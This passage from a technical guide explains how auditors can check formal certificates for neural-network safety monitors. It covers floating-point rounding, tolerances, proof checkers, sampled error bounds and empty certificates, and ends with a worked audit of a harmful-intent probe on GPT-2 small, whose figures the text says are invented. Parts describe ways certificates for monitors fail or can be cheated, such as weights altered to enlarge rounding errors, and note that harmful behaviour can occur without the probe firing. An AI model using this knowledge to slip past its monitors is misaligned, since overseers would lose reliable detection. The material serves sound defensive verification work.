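Quantisation, which replaces the weights with nearby values from a short list to save memory, raises the same problem. Suppose the score is 0.44x, with x between 0 and 4, so its maximum is 1.76, below a threshold of 2. Rounding the weight to the nearest quarter changes the score to 0.5x, which reaches 2 when x is 4. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, mentions tools that bound the difference between a network and its quantised version over a whole input region, but these tools assume both versions run in exact real arithmetic.

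### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and round after almost every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. A computer working from left to right in 32-bit precision returns 0, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 1. The order of additions in a real network can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

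Floating-point rounding errors can invalidate certificates. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied image classifiers with a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. They found pairs of images that the network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled out any such change. They also found that several standard implementations of the same network layer each had a different pattern of rounding errors.

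Szász and colleagues built networks to test whether verifiers allow for these differences. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them one at a time, and 0.11% when the same software processed them in groups of ten. None of the eight verifiers they tested accounted for every precision and order of addition that a deployed network might use.

Murray tested a certifier whose code had been formally proved correct and which did its own calculations exactly. Even so, some of its certificates were false for the networks as they ran in 32-bit arithmetic. For ordinary trained networks, the counterexamples changed the input by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the changes were about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. At the much larger radii normally used for these networks, a search over ordinary images in 32-bit arithmetic found no false certificates.

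The result was different when Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. A digit classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. For a classifier of small photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding is therefore probably a minor concern for a developer's own model when U is well below t, but a more serious one for an auditor who receives weights from someone with a reason to cheat.

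To account for rounding, the certificate must require U + E < t, where E is an upper limit on how much rounding can raise the score anywhere in X. Murray applies an equivalent check to image and tabular classifiers made of linear steps and ReLUs. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified. The last column shows the results when additional measurements from a 64-bit run are used to tighten the limit on rounding.

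| Task | Real arithmetic | Valid for 32-bit | Valid for 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic because its error bound for a sum of n products is useless once n times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. That error is 2⁻¹¹ in the standard 16-bit format, so n times the error is 1.5 for the 3,072-term sums in GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, the error is 2⁻⁸, and even a 768-term sum gives 3. Many chips reduce the actual error by adding 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, but Murray leaves that case to future work. The theory also doesn't yet cover residual connections or activation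 functions that introduce rounding, so it can't certify a transformer.

An auditor should assume that a certificate covers only real arithmetic unless it explicitly includes the number format the deployed model uses. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

### How a tolerance changes the claim

Allowing a small tolerance for rounding can cause a true claim to be judged false. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the highest score of any input in X is 1.99995. No input is flagged, so the claim is true. But if the rules count any score within 0.0001 of the threshold as a violation, the input that scores 1.99995 would be accepted as a counterexample.

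A tolerance on the inputs can have a larger effect. Suppose X is a ball of radius 0.001, the score at its centre is 1, and the score can rise by 950 per unit of distance. The maximum score on X is then 1.95. An input tolerance of 0.0001 extends the radius to 0.0011 and raises the maximum to 2.045.

For these reasons, the 2026 verification contest allows no tolerance on the input and doesn't let a near miss in the output overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues ran every submitted input through one fixed version of the same software. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on that software.

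Any tolerance in a certificate should make the proof harder. With a threshold of 2 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the proof should show that every score is below 1.9999. A bound of 2.0001 is not "close enough", because a score could still reach 2.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. An auditor does not have to trust the verifier if it also produces a proof that a much simpler program can check. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs for networks made of linear steps and ReLUs.

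The two-ReLU example from earlier shows how such a proof works. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the probe's score is s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the threshold is 2.5. The verifier splits the inputs by which ReLUs are on. For each case, it supplies a sum of terms that could not be negative if a flagged input existed:

| ReLUs that are on | Sum supplied as proof | Value |
|---|---|---|
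| Neither | (s − 2.5) + (0 − s) | −2.5 |
| First only | (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (s − 2.5) + (x₁ + x₂ − s) | −0.5 |
| Second only | (1 − x₁) + (1 + x₂) + (s − 2.5) + (x₁ − x₂ − s) | −0.5 |
| Both | 2(1 − x₁) + (s − 2.5) + (2x₁ − s) | −0.5 |

In the last row, 1 − x₁ can't be negative because x₁ is at most 1, s − 2.5 can't be negative if the input is flagged, and 2x₁ − s is zero because s = 2x₁ when both ReLUs are on. The row's sum therefore can't be negative for a flagged input, but the variables cancel and leave −0.5, so no such input exists in that case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that a suitable sum exists whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker only has to add up the terms and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, without repeating the search.

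Marabou already had a checker, but nobody had proved it correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new one written in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. The paper proves that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the original problem has no solution. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect the check.

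The newer checker was tested on proofs about a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. The tests excluded proof files of 5 megabytes or more, and the checker accepted all 456 that remained. Checking took about 25 to 27 seconds on average, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for Marabou to find the proof. The older checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average, so formal assurance made checking much slower even for these tiny networks. The tests also ran with some of Marabou's optimisations switched off, because the newer checker can't yet handle the proofs those produce.

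The checker confirms a claim about a network computed with real numbers. It does not show that the network file matches the deployed model or that the deployed model's arithmetic gives the same result. It also doesn't support attention or layer normalisation.

A system described as "formally verified" may be only partly verified. Murray's theorems, for example, have computer-checked proofs, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of ordinary Python without such a proof.

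### Estimates inside a proof

An upper bound is usually a sum of several terms, and each term must itself be an upper bound. If one of them comes from sampling, the total is an estimate, however rigorous the rest of the calculation is.

The multi-layer results of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* include a sampled error term with a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. For GPT-2's next-token predictions, the factor was set to 2 after an attack changed the predicted token in two cases certified with a factor of 1.5. Raising the factor removed both certificates and lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. The paper then reports no violations, but its count includes the cases used to choose the factor.

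An error term is safe only if it is at least as large as the true worst error. The paper also points out that its sampled error is at most 1.33% of a strict analytical bound and treats this as evidence that the estimate is safe, but an estimate can be far below the strict bound whether or not it is safe. If the true worst error is 1 and the strict bound is 100, estimates of 0.5 and 2 are both far below the bound, but only 2 is safe.

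A fixed safety factor is especially risky when the input has many dimensions. An eight-token input to GPT-2 small has 6,144 embedding entries. Suppose the error were the sum of 6,144 variables, each between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 6,144, but if we set each variable to −1 or 1 at random and repeat this 30 times, the largest sum is typically about 160, and a safety factor of two raises the estimate only to 320. Sampling may come much closer to the maximum of a real error term, but we can't tell how close from the samples alone.

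An auditor has reason to look more closely if a bound is described with words such as "empirical", "calibrated" or "safety factor", or defended on the grounds that no attack has found a counterexample. The auditor can also rerun the calculation with different random seeds. A changed result doesn't prove that the bound is invalid, since α-CROWN's random choices could lead to different slopes that are all valid, but the auditor should find out what the randomness affects.

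Another test compares certificates with the results of an attack that searches for violations. If the search finds a violation in even one certified case, the method is unsound. The reported totals can also show this, as they did for GPT-2's first layer, where the method certified more cases than the number in which the search found no violation.

### Certificates that are true but empty

A certificate can be correct and still provide no useful assurance. The simplest case is when a mistake, such as setting a lower limit above an upper limit, leaves X empty. Any claim about all members of an empty set is true, so the verifier will certify any threshold. The auditor should ask for at least one member of X, run it through the model and confirm that it is the intended prompt.

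A set can also be too small to matter to anyone who can only type text, like the embedding balls that contain no prompt but the original. The number format matters too when someone changes the embeddings directly. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just above 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so an embedding entry of that size can't change at all within a radius of 0.0001.

The threshold t may also be higher than any activation can score. For a probe that reads normalised activations, the auditor can calculate the maximum score exactly and compare it with t. In other cases, the auditor can run known positive examples. If none of them reaches t, the certificate probably holds because the monitor is insensitive, not because the input set is safe.

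The auditor can also test the verifier by lowering the threshold below the score of an input known to be in X. A sound verifier must then refuse to certify the claim. Murray ran a similar test using all the counterexamples from the earlier searches, and the new certifier rejected every one. A program that rejects everything would pass this test too, so the auditor also needs a case that the verifier can certify.

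Testing the probe on known positives also shows how much of the concept it misses at the chosen threshold. The test set must represent the concept well, and several of the checks in Li and colleagues' audit of safety probes address this. Harmful behaviour can also occur without the probe firing, so a certificate about the probe doesn't rule it out.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer presents a certificate for GPT-2 small that "small changes to this harmless prompt can't trigger our harmful-intent probe". The numbers below are invented. The full statement covers an eight-token question about baking bread, where each embedding entry can change by up to 0.001. The probe reads the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token, and its threshold is 2. The developer reports an upper bound of 1.2 on the probe's score.

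| Check | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The hash matches the deployed file | The proof concerns the right model |
| Number format | The proof uses real arithmetic; the model runs in bfloat16 | No guarantee for the running model |
| Layer, position and probe | All match the deployed monitor | No change |
| Input set | It contains the original prompt and no other text | Rewordings are not covered |
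| Threshold | 841 of 1,000 known harmful prompts reach it | The probe can fire, but misses 159 |
| Lowered threshold | At t = 0.3, below the prompt's own score, the verifier refuses to certify | The verifier passes this test |
| Error term | Twice the largest error in 30 samples | The bound of 1.2 is an estimate |

The auditor then breaks the upper bound into its terms. The original prompt scores 0.4, and the linear effect of changing the embeddings can add 0.5. The developer estimated the error by doubling the largest sampled value, 0.15, to 0.3, which brings the total to 1.2. A strict analytical bound on the error is 40. Replacing the estimate with this bound raises the upper bound to 40.9 and changes the verdict from "certified" to "undecided".

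A smaller input set can still have a real proof. If the strict error bound shrinks in proportion to the radius, as the linear effect does, a radius of 0.000039 gives

0.4 + 0.039 × (0.5 + 40) ≈ 1.98,

which is just below the threshold. The auditor can therefore sign this statement:

> In real arithmetic, with the weights in file F, changing each embedding entry of this prompt by up to 0.000039 can't raise the probe's score to 2 at the last token after layer 3.

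For an ordinary user, the auditor gets a more useful result by running the deployed model on the prompt. The prompt scores 0.43 in bfloat16, so the probe doesn't flag it. If the developer wants assurance about rewordings, the practical next step is to list them and run the deployed model on each.
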